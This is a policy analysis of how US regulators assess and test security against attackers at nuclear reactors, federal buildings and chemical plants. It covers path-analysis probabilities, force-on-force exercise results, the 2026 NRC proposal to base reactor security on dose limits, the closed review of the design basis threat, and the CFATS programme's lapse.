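A route becomes a scenario when the analysts specify what each attacker is doing at every moment, who waits for whom, and what equipment they bring. The analysts choose the best tactics for the attackers that the profile allows. Attackers generally do best by avoiding detection until they pass the critical detection point and hurrying afterwards, when an alarm can no longer bring the responders in time. A credible scenario stays within the capabilities in the DBT and covers the whole mission, not just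 the defeat of one sensor.

Analysts cannot study every combination of route and tactic in this detail, so they look for a few scenarios that bound the rest. One scenario bounds another if any defence that defeats it would also defeat the other. Six people attacking a door with power tools will normally bound four people attacking the same door with the same tools. The six do not bound four people who arrive quietly by boat, because stopping the quieter group depends on different sensors. PathTrace, a more recent program from Sandia National Laboratories, reflects this by searching separately for the most vulnerable, the quickest and the stealthiest routes.

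The guards may also be most likely to lose on a route other than the one with the lowest P_I. For example, they might reliably interrupt attackers at one building but have to fight them there from a poor position. P_I and P_N therefore have to describe the same scenario. One method multiplies P_I from a route model by P_N from a crude model of numbers and weapons. The slides for Sandia National Laboratories' 2007 course call this method "now-discredited", and the course kept it only because students had no time for anything better. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2015) still give P_I × P_N as the measure of overall effectiveness.

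The two positions are compatible. The probability of interrupting attackers and then defeating them, P_E, equals the probability of interruption multiplied by P_N, as long as P_N is the chance of winning after that particular interruption. It is a mistake to estimate the two probabilities separately and assume that they describe the same interruption. Analysts now prefer to simulate the whole scenario and estimate P_E directly.

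Planners can test an attack scenario by talking it through over a map or model of the site, simulating it on a computer, or staging a mock attack. A tabletop discussion is the cheapest of these and a full mock attack the most expensive. According to NNSA, computer simulations extrapolate from what happened in exercises and drills, so they do not provide independent evidence about how people fight.

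### What the formula leaves out

An insider can change any number in the formula, so analysts can model one who helps outsiders by adjusting the detection probabilities, delays and response times. Suppose that, in the example with basic tools, an employee lets the attackers through the middle layer without an alarm. That layer's probability of detection drops from 0.8 to zero, and P_I drops from 0.90 to 0.5, the same drop as with the better tools.

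An insider acting alone is harder to analyse. They may have a legitimate reason to be next to the target, so there may be no route to map and no barrier delay to measure. Sandia National Laboratories taught students to work through such cases by hand on worksheets, considering what each kind of employee knows, which areas they may enter and what they have the authority to do. The result depends heavily on the imagination of the people filling in the worksheets.

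Deception causes a different problem because the formula for P_I treats the layers as independent, but a disguise that fools one guard will probably fool the next. Analysts can give a door separate detection probabilities for people who break it down and people with false papers, but this doesn't account for the dependence between layers. In the example with basic tools, if everyone who gets past the middle layer unnoticed also got past the outer one unnoticed, P_I is 0.8 instead of 0.90. A false alarm elsewhere on the site could also draw the responders away, and the 150-second figure for their response would no longer hold.

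Finally, the attackers can choose their plan after seeing the defence. The method partly allows for this by rating the site on its weakest route, as if the attackers knew all the numbers. But it evaluates one fixed defence at a time, so it can't be used on its own to decide where to place a limited number of guards when the attackers will respond to their placement.

### Attacker-defender models

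One reply uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. In a basic attacker-defender model, the defender chooses an arrangement first. The attackers observe it and choose the attack with the lowest P_E. The defender expects this, so it chooses the arrangement whose lowest P_E is highest.

Suppose an invented site has a north side and a south side and only one patrol, which can cover one of them. The table gives P_E for each combination:

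| Patrol | Attack from the north | Attack from the south | Result if the attackers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always north | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always south | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Random: north on one day in three, otherwise south | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the patrol always guards the weaker south side, the attackers come from the north. Choosing the side at random is better than always guarding the same one, provided that the attackers can learn only how often the patrol covers each side and not where it is on the day. An analyst who studied one defence at a time would probably not have found this, because the patrol has no fixed place to enter in the diagram.

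These models can also include several sites, which matters because stronger protection at one plant may lead attackers to choose another. A regulator that assesses each plant separately would count the improvement at the first without noticing the added danger at the second.

The models need information that the DBT does not contain, especially what the attackers want and how much they know. Attackers who care more about publicity than about causing a release may not choose the attack with the lowest P_E. The solution can also be wrong if the modeller overlooked one of the attackers' options.

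The models also do not remove the need to choose a profile. Attackers who learn that a site prepares for six people can bring eight. A model can account for this only if adding people has a disadvantage for the attackers, such as a higher chance that the police discover the group. The NRC's staff made a similar argument in 2003, when they decided against assuming a larger force. A model would need an estimate of how much each extra person raises the risk of discovery, and there is too little evidence on attacks to make one.

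### Force-on-force exercises

The NRC uses force-on-force exercises to test whether guards will follow the plan under pressure, which cannot be determined by calculation. In these exercises, a team playing the attacker described in the DBT stages mock attacks on a plant. The agency calls the exercises the most realistic test short of a real attack.

In the form of the exercise that the NRC used up to 2025, inspectors first walked around the site, studied the guards' positions and talked through attacks over a model of the site. They then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. In the second phase, mock attackers tried to reach a complete target set and pretend to destroy it. At fuel plants with weapons-usable material, they could try to steal the material instead. The plant's normal guards stayed on duty in case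 of a real attack, while a second group took part in the exercise. Electronic equipment simulated the shooting.

The mock attackers may use only the numbers, weapons, explosives and tactics in the DBT. The guards pretend to call the police, and GAO pointed out that the exercises do not directly test the response of outside forces. The exercises therefore test only the operator's share of the defence, not the state's.

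Before November 2004 the NRC held these inspections about once every eight years at each site. It then restarted the programme on a three-year cycle, and in 2005 Congress made that interval mandatory. The law also requires that the exercises simulate the DBT as far as practicable and that the NRC limit conflicts of interest. In 2006 an inspection typically included three mock attacks over three days, but by 2025 the number of attacks had fallen to two.

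NRC staff prefer two exercises to one because a single exercise may end quickly or test only a narrow kind of attack, according to the agency's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

### Published results

The NRC publishes totals but keeps the details of each exercise secret. In 2025 it carried out 17 of these inspections at power plants and one at a fuel plant. They included 33 exercises:

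| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | the plant carried out its approved strategy effectively | 30 |
| Marginal | the guards prevented the loss of a complete target set, but the attackers "destroyed" part of one | 1 |
| Ineffective | the plant did not show that it could carry out its strategy effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | a problem such as poor control of the exercise left the outcome unclear | 0 |

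The NRC cancelled another three exercises, two because of the weather and one because of a lapse in government funding. From 2018 to 2025 there were eight ineffective exercises, between zero and two a year.

This is a good record, but it is weaker evidence about any one plant than it seems. If a site's two exercises are independent, a site with a true P_E of 0.72, as in the example, will win both about 52 per cent of the time, and a site with a P_E of 0.40 will win both 16 per cent of the time. Two wins are some evidence that a plant is not very weak, but they cannot distinguish an adequate defence from an excellent one, and the next test is three years away. The national total covers more exercises, but they took place at different sites with different scenarios, so the share of wins is not the P_E of any particular plant.

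The NRC classed all eight ineffective exercises as "Green" findings, its lowest level, meaning very low security significance. The agency need take no further action on such findings once the plant has corrected the problem. Green is a surprisingly mild label for a test in which the plant failed to show an effective defence. The agency's staff have argued that pauses and simulated actions can distort a result, which is a reason both to avoid punishing a plant heavily for one exercise and to be cautious about exercises that plants win.

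### GAO's criticisms

In 2003 GAO recommended more frequent exercises, laser equipment to register hits, and mock attackers who were trained in terrorist tactics and could use everything in the DBT. The NRC adopted these changes. GAO then watched three inspections at two sites and thought the programme had improved greatly, but it reported several ways the guards might perform better in the exercises than in a real attack.

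Some problems involved leaked information. On a safety tour before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have revealed that evening's targets to the guards. At another inspection, the guards could see the mock attackers taking up positions inside the protected area. Many people also knew the scenarios in advance, although they had signed promises not to disclose them. The NRC responded by changing the procedure for safety tours and telling inspectors to watch for signs that guards knew too much.

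The timing was also predictable. Plants had 8 to 12 weeks' notice of an inspection, and the mock attack usually began soon after the start of the agreed period, though NRC officials said that the attackers sometimes waited longer. Real attackers would give no notice, but some is hard to avoid in a test because the plant has to provide a second group of guards and keep everyone safe.

Other problems made the results harder to interpret. The laser equipment did not always work well. The plants supplied the controllers, who follow each participant and help to decide what happened, and one plant used volunteers from its staff with no background in security. The exercises also ended as soon as the guards had stopped the attackers, so if that happened near the fence, the inner defences went untested. Even the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute thought it would be more useful to let the attackers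 continue and challenge each layer.

NRC staff have since said that the exercises can put guards at a disadvantage because some tactics are hard to simulate fairly. Plants have also argued with inspectors over the scenarios because of what the staff call a "win or lose" mindset. The staff gave this as one reason for changes that the agency approved in 2026, which give plants a larger role in the exercises.

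At one inspection that GAO watched, the exercises exposed a weakness that the plant's approved security plan had not prevented. Some or all of the attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards should have been credited with stopping them first. GAO called the site's ability to defend itself against the DBT "at best questionable". The company told GAO that it spent another $37 million on security over the next six months, and the NRC concluded at a second inspection that the defence was adequate.

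GAO also reported that in two of the exercises, guards left their outer positions and moved inside once they had accounted for the number of attackers in the DBT. This was reasonable in an exercise, because the rules did not allow any more attackers. In a real attack, others could still be outside, and guards who have always trained against the same number may not expect them.

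## The US proposal to base reactor security on radiation limits

The NRC keeps secret how strong an attacker the reactor DBT assumes, but the guards' goal is public. They must stop attackers from badly damaging the reactor core or sabotaging the spent fuel. Both the assumed attacker and the guards' goal are now under revision. On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations. Section 5(g) calls for reactor security rules that "reduce unnecessary burdens" and are "responsive to credible risks".

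A risk may lack credibility because nobody capable is likely to attack, or because a successful attack would do little harm. That passage of the order could mean either, and the NRC has started work on both. A rule proposed in June 2026 would change how much harm the guards have to prevent, and it was open to public comment. The NRC is reviewing the assumed attacker separately, in closed meetings.

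### From core damage to a dose

In its notice of 26 June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed that plants prevent any release of radioactive material that would cause doses above its "dose reference values", which it already uses to judge whether a reactor's design suits its site. 10 CFR 50.34 sets two such values, both at 25 rem, five times the yearly limit for American radiation workers. One applies to a person who spends any two hours at the edge of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor that the owner controls. The other applies to a person who stays at the outer edge of a larger, thinly populated zone for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass. According to a footnote in the same section, 25 rem is a reference for evaluating designs, not an acceptable emergency dose for the public.

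The NRC proposed the change mainly because "core damage" may mean little for some new designs, such as reactors whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt. A dose limit works for any design. It also allows lighter security at reactors too small to release much radioactive material, which is the graded approach the IAEA recommends.

For a conventional reactor, however, the new goal is much weaker than the old one. Under 50.34, a licence applicant must assume that much of the core melts and show that the dose outside stays below 25 rem if the containment building leaks no more than expected. A meltdown inside an intact containment therefore already falls below the limit. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted, but the NRC estimated that nobody at the site boundary received as much as 0.1 rem.

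Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). His main objection, made in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), is that the agency would no longer count a meltdown caused by terrorists as radiological sabotage, even if it were as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (UCS, 2026) adds that even a larger release than in 1979 would be acceptable under the proposal. Both statements are correct about the proposed limit, but a plant would first have to show that the assumed attackers could not also defeat its containment.

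The NRC replies that existing plants would meet the new goal by continuing to prevent core damage, and that none would have to change anything, though they could choose to adopt the new goal. It also asks commenters how the change would affect current plants, and whether it would help new ones, since another rule already offers them a flexible goal. If the NRC expects operating reactors to keep preventing core damage, it could keep that requirement for them and apply the dose limit only to designs to which the concept of core damage doesn't apply.

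A dose limit for one person also leaves out how many people receive the dose and how much land the release contaminates. GAO criticised the Department of Energy in 2004 for a similar gap in its sabotage thresholds. In 2007 the NRC left airliners out of the DBT partly because its studies had found that a crash was unlikely both to damage the core and to release enough radioactivity to affect public health. The new proposal would extend that reasoning to attackers on the ground, whom guards can stop.

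### Achievable target sets

A plant that adopts the new goal would have to look for "achievable target sets". A target set is achievable if it meets three conditions:

- The attackers in the DBT are able to destroy or disable it.
- Once the attackers can no longer interfere, the plant cannot limit the damage before the release exceeds the dose values.
- Its loss leads irreversibly to a release above those values.

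The second condition gives credit for repairs. If attackers wreck a cooling system but the operators can connect another one before much radiation escapes, the set is not achievable. The results of the analysis would determine how much of 10 CFR 73.55, the main security rule for reactors, applies to the plant:

| What the plant can show | What it must do |
|---|---|
| No achievable target sets, without relying on operators, detection or guards | nothing more under 73.55; rules on computer security, staff screening, drug testing and secret information still apply where relevant |
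| No achievable target sets, but only with the help of such measures | follow the applicable parts of 73.55 and ensure that those measures will work |
| One or more achievable target sets | follow 73.55 |

The first row is a reasonable reward for a design that stays safe whatever the assumed attackers do. A plant in this group could also drop psychological assessments of its staff and formal training in spotting suspicious behaviour. That makes sense only if the analysis assumed that the attackers had a capable insider, because the plant would give up some of its means of finding one.

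In the second row, a plant may count its own armed guards towards the finding that it has no achievable target sets, and then limit its security programme to the measures it has counted. The plant must keep those guards effective, but the case for a smaller programme would then depend partly on how well they fight, which the NRC plans to test less.

Under the proposal, sites that keep spent fuel in dry casks, away from an operating reactor's protected area, could choose rules that do not require them to defend against the DBT. Many of these sites now have to ask for individual exemptions. The NRC argues that the casks are robust and that there is no fuelled reactor nearby to sabotage.

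### Guards, police and savings

Plants have had to defend against the DBT attackers with "high assurance", a phrase the notice would replace with "reasonable assurance". The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same thing in practice and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. Neither phrase corresponds to a published probability of defeating the attackers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the required level of protection has changed.

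Each plant must currently have at least ten armed responders. Under the proposal, the plant would work out how many it needs to defeat the design-basis threat. It could rely partly on police or other armed responders from outside, or entirely on them if the Commission agrees in advance. Detailed requirements for barriers, searches and lighting would mostly move into voluntary guidance.

UCS objects that police have other duties, may arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight terrorists. The method for calculating interruption shows the timing problem. If guards on the site need 150 seconds to respond and police need 15 minutes (both figures are invented), police can interrupt only attackers whom the barriers delay for more than 15 minutes after the first timely alarm. Few existing plants were probably built to provide that much delay, but engineers could design a new reactor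 to do so, for example by putting it underground. Canada also counts outside forces towards the defence of a high-security site, but together with the site's own forces.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the rule would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily one discounts future savings. This is about $45 million to $52 million a year. Almost all of the savings would go to the industry, and some would come from looser drug-testing rules.

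The estimated saving is surprisingly small. American plants employed about 8,000 security officers in 2007. At an illustrative cost of $100,000 each, they would cost $800 million a year, and the rule would save about 6 per cent of that. Either the NRC expects few plants to cut their guard forces deeply, or its estimate leaves out most of the voluntary cuts. UCS claims that the rule's clear objective is to let owners slash security spending, but the NRC's forecast suggests a more modest effect on existing plants.

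The proposal tightens the rules for Category II material, which includes some of the more highly enriched fuel for new reactors. UCS calls this a "bright spot". The NRC wrote the existing rules in 1979. After 2001 it issued additional orders for the categories above and below, but not for Category II, because only research and other non-power reactors held it. Under the proposal, sites with this material would have to detect intruders promptly and delay anyone trying to steal it in bulk.

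### The review of the attacker

The notice's list of changes to the physical security rules does not include 10 CFR 73.1, the section that describes the DBT, and the proposed requirements still refer to the threat "as stated in § 73.1". The NRC could still change the assumed attacker, because it can revise the secret details behind that text without a new rule.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, sent the NRC its "Industry Recommendations on Design Basis Threat Revisions" on 28 October 2025. The letter is not public. On 5 February 2026, NRC staff held a three-hour closed meeting with NEI to clarify the recommendations. *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (Simonian, 2026) lists 29 attendees. Thirteen came from the NRC, five from NEI, nine from plant operators and an alliance of operators, and two from RhinoCorps,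 a company that simulates attacks on guarded sites. The list includes nobody from an intelligence agency, a state government or a campaign group.

The NRC scheduled another closed meeting with the industry for 15 July. Its notice, *Closed Meeting with Industry to Discuss the Design Basis Threat* (2026), ties the discussion to the executive order. Five days earlier, the agency had released a record of a closed meeting on the DBT with "cleared stakeholders", whom the title does not identify. The commissioners then voted 5 to 0 to close a meeting set for 26 August. The NRC's *Full Written Explanation* (2026) gives that meeting's subject as "Proposed Changes to the Design Basis Threat", so the agency had specific changes to discuss by August.

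No decision had become public by early October 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2026 Commission Papers* (2026), a list of the commissioners' decisions, contains none on the DBT, but the agency last updated it the day after the August meeting, and a classified decision might not appear there. The June proposal was not final either. In October the NRC finished a different rule, on reusing test data from other departments, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations since the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

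Nobody outside the agency can say whether the assumed attacker will become weaker. A weaker attacker seems more likely than a stronger one, because the industry asked for changes and the order that prompted the review was meant to reduce burdens. But new intelligence could justify a stronger one, and the agency might remove some capabilities while adding others.

The process again raises GAO's 2006 concern that the industry's views could influence the threat assessment. It is mildly reassuring that the official who recorded the February meeting works in a policy branch, because GAO had wanted someone other than the threat analysts to deal with the companies. It would help to know whether the analysts had finished their assessment before NEI's letter arrived, but the NRC has not published that.

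The June notice also hints at how the NRC now thinks about attackers. The agency justifies letting plants view secret security documents on networked computers by citing the DBT's focus on "threats posed by non-state actors". In 2007 it said that the DBT takes no account of who sponsors an attacker. These positions are consistent if the DBT describes what non-state groups can do, whoever sends them. But such a description is a poor guide to computer security, because a foreign intelligence service might steal the documents even if it would never send people to attack the plant.

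### Two ways to require less

Assuming a weaker attacker, which evidence about terrorists can support, reduces the protection a plant needs. So does accepting more damage, which evidence about reactors can support.

Suppose a reactor depends on one tank for cooling, and the plant has no backup and cannot make repairs in time. If attackers destroy the tank, the core melts but the containment holds, and the highest dose at the boundary is 8 rem (the doses here are invented). If they also breach the containment, the highest dose is 60 rem.

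| Goal | DBT attackers can do both | DBT attackers can do only one |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent core damage | guards must protect the tank | guards must protect the tank from a weaker force |
| Keep the dose below 25 rem | guards must protect either the tank or the containment | no achievable target sets, so the plant may escape most of the security rule |

In this example, the two changes together remove the need for guards, but neither does so alone, because whether a target set counts as achievable depends on both the dose and the abilities of the DBT attackers. Under the present goal, a somewhat weaker DBT mostly means that a plant needs somewhat less protection, but under the proposed goal it could also move a plant from the last row of the NRC's scheme to the first.

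Commenters on the June proposal could not take this into account because they did not know how the closed review would change the assumed attacker. The NRC could solve part of the problem without revealing secrets by finishing the DBT review first and then reporting how many plants, or which types of new design, would have no achievable target sets under the old attacker and under the new one.

### Drones

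Drones are the clearest example of a capability that has spread since the NRC last rewrote the public DBT. In the 2007 text, the attackers have land and water vehicles but no aircraft, and Lyman writes that the agency never required defences against attack by "jets or drones". The physical security section of the June notice mentions uncrewed aircraft only in the rules on reporting suspicious activity. The NRC would replace "aircraft" there with "crewed/uncrewed aviation-related assets" and let plants report to the appropriate federal aviation office.

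The secret documents might already include a small drone in the assumed attackers' equipment, for example to watch the guards. Treating drones as a separate means of attack would probably require a new rule, because the public text mentions only land and water. The agency belongs to a committee with the Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, and one of the committee's working groups covers uncrewed systems.

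The NRC's arguments for excluding airliners do not all apply to drones. It had said that only the armed forces could stop a hijacked jet, and that terrorists would first have to get past airport security. Drone attackers would not have to, because anyone can buy a drone. In this respect drones resemble the truck bomb, which the NRC added to the DBT in 1994 partly because attackers could obtain everything they needed inside the country. But a small drone carries far less than a truck, and American law generally does not let private guards shoot down or jam drones.

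As with the truck bomb, the NRC could add the drone to the DBT and let plants choose a defence, which would not have to stop the drone in flight. If the agency has concluded that a drone could not cause a serious release, adding it would cost plants very little.

### Plants that run their own tests

The NRC has also changed how it tests guards. Since the start of 2026 it has run one mock attack instead of two at each plant every three years, and watched another that the plant runs itself. In February its staff proposed going back to two NRC exercises in a single visit. The commissioners kept the single exercise, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the memorandum of 2 April that records their decision. They also decided that after the current three-year cycle the NRC will stop running exercises and only observe one that the plant conducts. The staff have until June 2028 to present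 a plan for this, including how plants will manage without the mock attackers and laser equipment the NRC now provides.

One exercise provides less information about a plant than two. In the earlier invented examples, a plant with a true P_E of 0.72 was about three times as likely as a plant with a P_E of 0.40 to win both of its exercises, but it is less than twice as likely to win a single exercise.

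Plants can choose to write the scenarios even before the handover. The NRC picks the targets, the directions of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and the plant turns these into a detailed plan for the agency to approve. Jeremy Groom, then acting head of the NRC's reactor office, said this would add realism because plants "know their facilities better than we do" (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, Nuclear News, 2026). Plants do know their facilities better, and attackers with an insider would know the plant well too. But a company has a reason to write a scenario that its guards can win. The NRC's staff acknowledged that the quality of scenarios might vary between plants and that people might see the agency's oversight as less direct.

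The agency will also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", and losing an exercise will no longer count as a violation in itself. Inspectors will still check that the plant corrects its weaknesses. Groom expects both sides to learn more if they worry less about who won. But the annual report to Congress will no longer give formal results, which were almost the only public evidence of how well the guards perform.

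Staff also plan to adopt a scoring system, which they can do without a vote. The system, which the industry is developing, would limit how many of the DBT's capabilities the mock attackers may combine in one exercise. The Department of Energy already uses a similar one. A limit is partly justified, because an attack that combines all of the most dangerous capabilities may be as unrealistic as the composite profiles that the IAEA warned against. However, the stated aim is to keep scenarios "reasonable for a private security force to defend against", and the NRC already applied that standard when it chose the DBT. Applying it again in the exercises means that plants train against a weaker attacker than the one they are supposed to defeat.

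Lyman calls the handover "legally dubious" and points out that the staff had not offered it as an option. The law that sets the three-year cycle states that "the Commission shall conduct security evaluations" and requires the Commission to limit conflicts of interest. The NRC could argue that it conducts an evaluation by watching the plant's exercise. The conflict-of-interest requirement makes that reading harder to defend, particularly if the plant also supplies the attackers.

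Lyman recounts that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that 27 of them failed to stop mock attackers from simulating a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. The NRC cancelled the programme that summer, then reinstated it after David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, objected and the dispute reached the press. The industry then proposed to run the exercises itself, with the NRC observing. The agency was about to agree when the attacks of September 2001 made that politically impossible. By Lyman's count, 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year, which roughly matches the NRC's figures.

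The record since 2004 partly supports both sides. The industry can argue that guards who nearly always win need fewer tests, but Lyman can reply that the guards improved under frequent tests run by outsiders, and that earlier results show how plants performed before that. His argument seems stronger, because the good results come from the system that the NRC is about to replace.

### How safe plants already are

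The exercises are part of a wider reduction in oversight. The staff expected routine security inspection at a plant to fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, even with two NRC exercises in each cycle. The NRC has also abolished the separate security office it created after 2001. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, an account by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that the staff can change reactor oversight in future without a vote unless a majority of commissioners asks for one. Notice of such changes will not always be public.

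Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defended the cuts in March 2026, during American and Israeli strikes on Iran. He called nuclear plants "among the most hardened and most well-protected industrial facilities in the country" and said they were probably not the most attractive target (Camacho, 2026, *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*). In June he argued that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC, 2026, *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*).

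Plants may well be unattractive targets, but that is partly because they are well guarded, and the IAEA tells regulators to ignore existing defences when they decide which attackers matter. Nieh's argument about technology is better. Modern cameras can see in the dark, so it makes more sense to require plants to detect intruders than to prescribe a level of lighting. Lyman also thinks technology has changed the threat, but he points to military-grade drones and AI-assisted computer attacks, which help the attackers.

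The two sides differ most over reactors that have not been built yet. The NRC wants to make it easier to build new types of small reactor, some of which may be unable to release a dangerous amount of radiation. Lyman worries that companies will build scores of them in more places and closer to towns. The NRC justifies fewer drills and exercises largely by citing existing plants' mature training programmes and long experience, which a new company would not have. The agency has asked commenters whether new reactors should get the same reductions from the start. Requiring them to show good results first would be more consistent with the NRC's reasoning.

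## Chemical plants, substations and federal buildings

American power reactors occupy only a few dozen sites, so the NRC can study each plant's security plan and test it with mock attacks. That would be impractical for thousands of chemical plants, substations and government offices, most of which could do much less harm. The United States has used a different method for each group. All three methods begin by sorting sites to find those that need the most protection, but they differ in how much the government decides about the attacker.

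### Federal buildings

In April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed much of a federal office building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. That October President Clinton created the Interagency Security Committee (ISC) to write common security standards for civilian agencies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) now chairs the committee, which had 64 member departments and agencies when it published its standard, the *Risk Management Process* (2021). The standard applies to every building in the country that federal employees occupy for nonmilitary work, whether the government owns or rents it.

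The Interagency Security Committee's restricted Design-Basis Threat Report catalogues attacks and crimes rather than describing a single attacker. According to the committee's public summary, *Risk Management Process* (2022), the catalogue contains 33 "undesirable events" in nine categories, ranging from vandalism and robbery to arson, gunfire and vehicle bombs. For each event, the report gives a baseline threat, a starting estimate of the threat to a typical federal building, and profiles the type, composition and capabilities of the people who might cause it.

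An entry such as a vehicle bomb combines part of an attacker profile (explosives and a vehicle) with part of an attack scenario (driving the vehicle up to the building). With entries like this, security staff can work through the catalogue instead of inventing scenarios for every building, and the committee can revise one entry without rewriting the others. But the catalogue covers only the attacks the committee thought of, and it can miss combinations that don't have their own entries.

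How much protection a building needs depends on its facility security level, from I to V. Five factors determine the level. In the 2021 edition each factor scored one to four points, and the total gave a preliminary level: I for 5 to 7 points, II for 8 to 12, III for 13 to 17 and IV for 18 to 20. Here are two invented buildings:

| Factor | Local benefits office | Regional courthouse |
|---|---|---|
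| Importance of the work done there | 1 | 3 |
| Symbolic value | 1 | 3 |
| Number of people | 2 | 4 |
| Floor area | 2 | 3 |
| Threat to the agencies inside | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 17 |
| Preliminary level | II | III |

Officials can move a building up or down one level to account for factors that the scores don't cover. The courthouse is one point short of level IV, so a series of high-profile trials might justify moving it up. Level V has no point range, and agencies reserve it for one-of-a-kind buildings with very high importance or symbolic value.

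The factors indicate both how much harm an attack could do (the number of people) and how likely one is (symbolic value and the threat to the tenants). A building can therefore reach a high level even if losing it would not be especially dangerous. The Department of Energy made a similar judgement in 2003, when it assumed that more terrorists would come for a complete weapon than for plutonium.

Each security level has a baseline level of protection, from minimum at level I to very high at level V. Security specialists then assess the threat, the building's weaknesses and the likely consequences for each event in the catalogue, and recommend protection above or below the baseline. The benefits office might keep its low baseline against vehicle bombs but add guards at the counter because clients have threatened the staff.

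The Interagency Security Committee wants protection to come as close as possible to the level of risk "without exceeding" it, so too much protection is also a mistake. That makes sense for offices that the public has to visit, and for a government that must divide its security money among many buildings. The reactor DBT, by contrast, sets only a minimum, and a utility may spend as much more as it likes.

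Where several agencies share a building, their representatives form a committee that votes on the recommendations, and the agencies pay for the measures it approves. If the committee rejects a measure, it has to record that it accepts the risk. The members work in the building, so they have a strong reason to care about the result. But they may know little about security, and the money usually has to come from budgets meant for other work.

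In Executive Order 14111, signed in November 2023, President Biden directed the Interagency Security Committee to monitor compliance with its standards. The committee responded by publishing benchmarks that help agencies assess how far they have carried out the standards (Interagency Security Committee, 2024). These self-assessments are weaker evidence than an outsider's inspection, because an agency that has misunderstood a standard may also misjudge its own compliance.

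According to Security Magazine, GAO has called the committee's process a "gold standard" for federal facilities, but in 2014 GAO reported that only three of the nine agencies it examined had risk assessment methods that fully met the committee's standard. The current edition restricts when agencies can rely on the baseline level of protection, according to GovEvents' *ISC Updates to the Risk Management Process*. That may help a little, because agencies that can't use the baseline have more reason to assess their own buildings.

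The introduction to the current edition of the Interagency Security Committee's *The Risk Management Process* (2024) cites a DHS warning about lone offenders and small groups who attack with little notice. People planning security for an office building therefore should not count on the advance warning that the NRC's staff expected for larger groups.

### Chemical plants

An attack on a chemical plant, like one on a reactor, may harm people outside the fence. In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate security at the most dangerous plants, and DHS issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, later ran the programme.

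The programme's rules applied to facilities that held set amounts of listed chemicals, according to Williams Mullen's *EPA Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Lapse* (2024). DHS listed more than 300 chemicals because attackers could release them onto neighbours, steal them to make weapons, or contaminate them. Companies reported what they held, and the department decided which sites were high-risk and put those in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. About 3,300 sites were in the high-risk group in July 2023, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. That is at least fifty times the number of power reactor sites.

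DHS gave these companies standard types of attack to assess, such as a vehicle bomb or a theft with inside help, rather than a single DBT. They also had to meet 18 performance standards, which covered areas such as controlling access, detecting and delaying intruders, vetting staff and protecting computers. DHS expected more from sites in the higher tiers. Each company wrote and paid for its own security plan, and government inspectors checked the plan and then the site.

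The law barred DHS from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular measure. One company could delay intruders with a stronger fence and another by moving the dangerous tanks further inside the site. This approach is more flexible than the fixed requirements that a regulator derives from the IAEA's representative threat statement, and it suits an industry whose sites range from refineries to small warehouses. It also gives inspectors more work, because they must judge whether each unusual combination of measures is good enough.

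In 2013, six years into the programme, GAO estimated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to review its backlog of about 3,120 plans. GAO also found that DHS based the tiers mainly on how many people an attack could kill, without considering economic damage or how vulnerable each site was.

Leaving vulnerability out of the tiers is easier to defend than GAO's criticism suggests, because a plant's good security should not move it into a tier with weaker security requirements. The IAEA's screening follows the same principle. Leaving out economic damage is harder to justify, because the programme's own regulations called for DHS to consider it.

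The main published evidence that the programme worked is a DHS figure, reported by Bulk Transporter, that facilities increased their security measures by almost 60 per cent. The increase is probably real, but a count of measures does not show whether they would stop an attacker. The programme had no exercises like the NRC's, so the public has little else to judge it by.

Congress had always given the programme an expiry date. It had extended the authority four times with support from both parties, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports that a motion to take up the bill was blocked in the Senate on 26 July. The senators left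 for their summer recess, and the authority expired on 28 July.

Few people in Congress had argued that chemical plants no longer needed protection. In the House debate (Congressional Record, 2023), a member who wanted reforms was willing to extend the expiration date first because the committee's chairman had promised a bipartisan working group on the reforms. The chemical industry's trade associations also asked for the renewal. Companies that had already paid for security probably did not want competitors to save money by doing without it.

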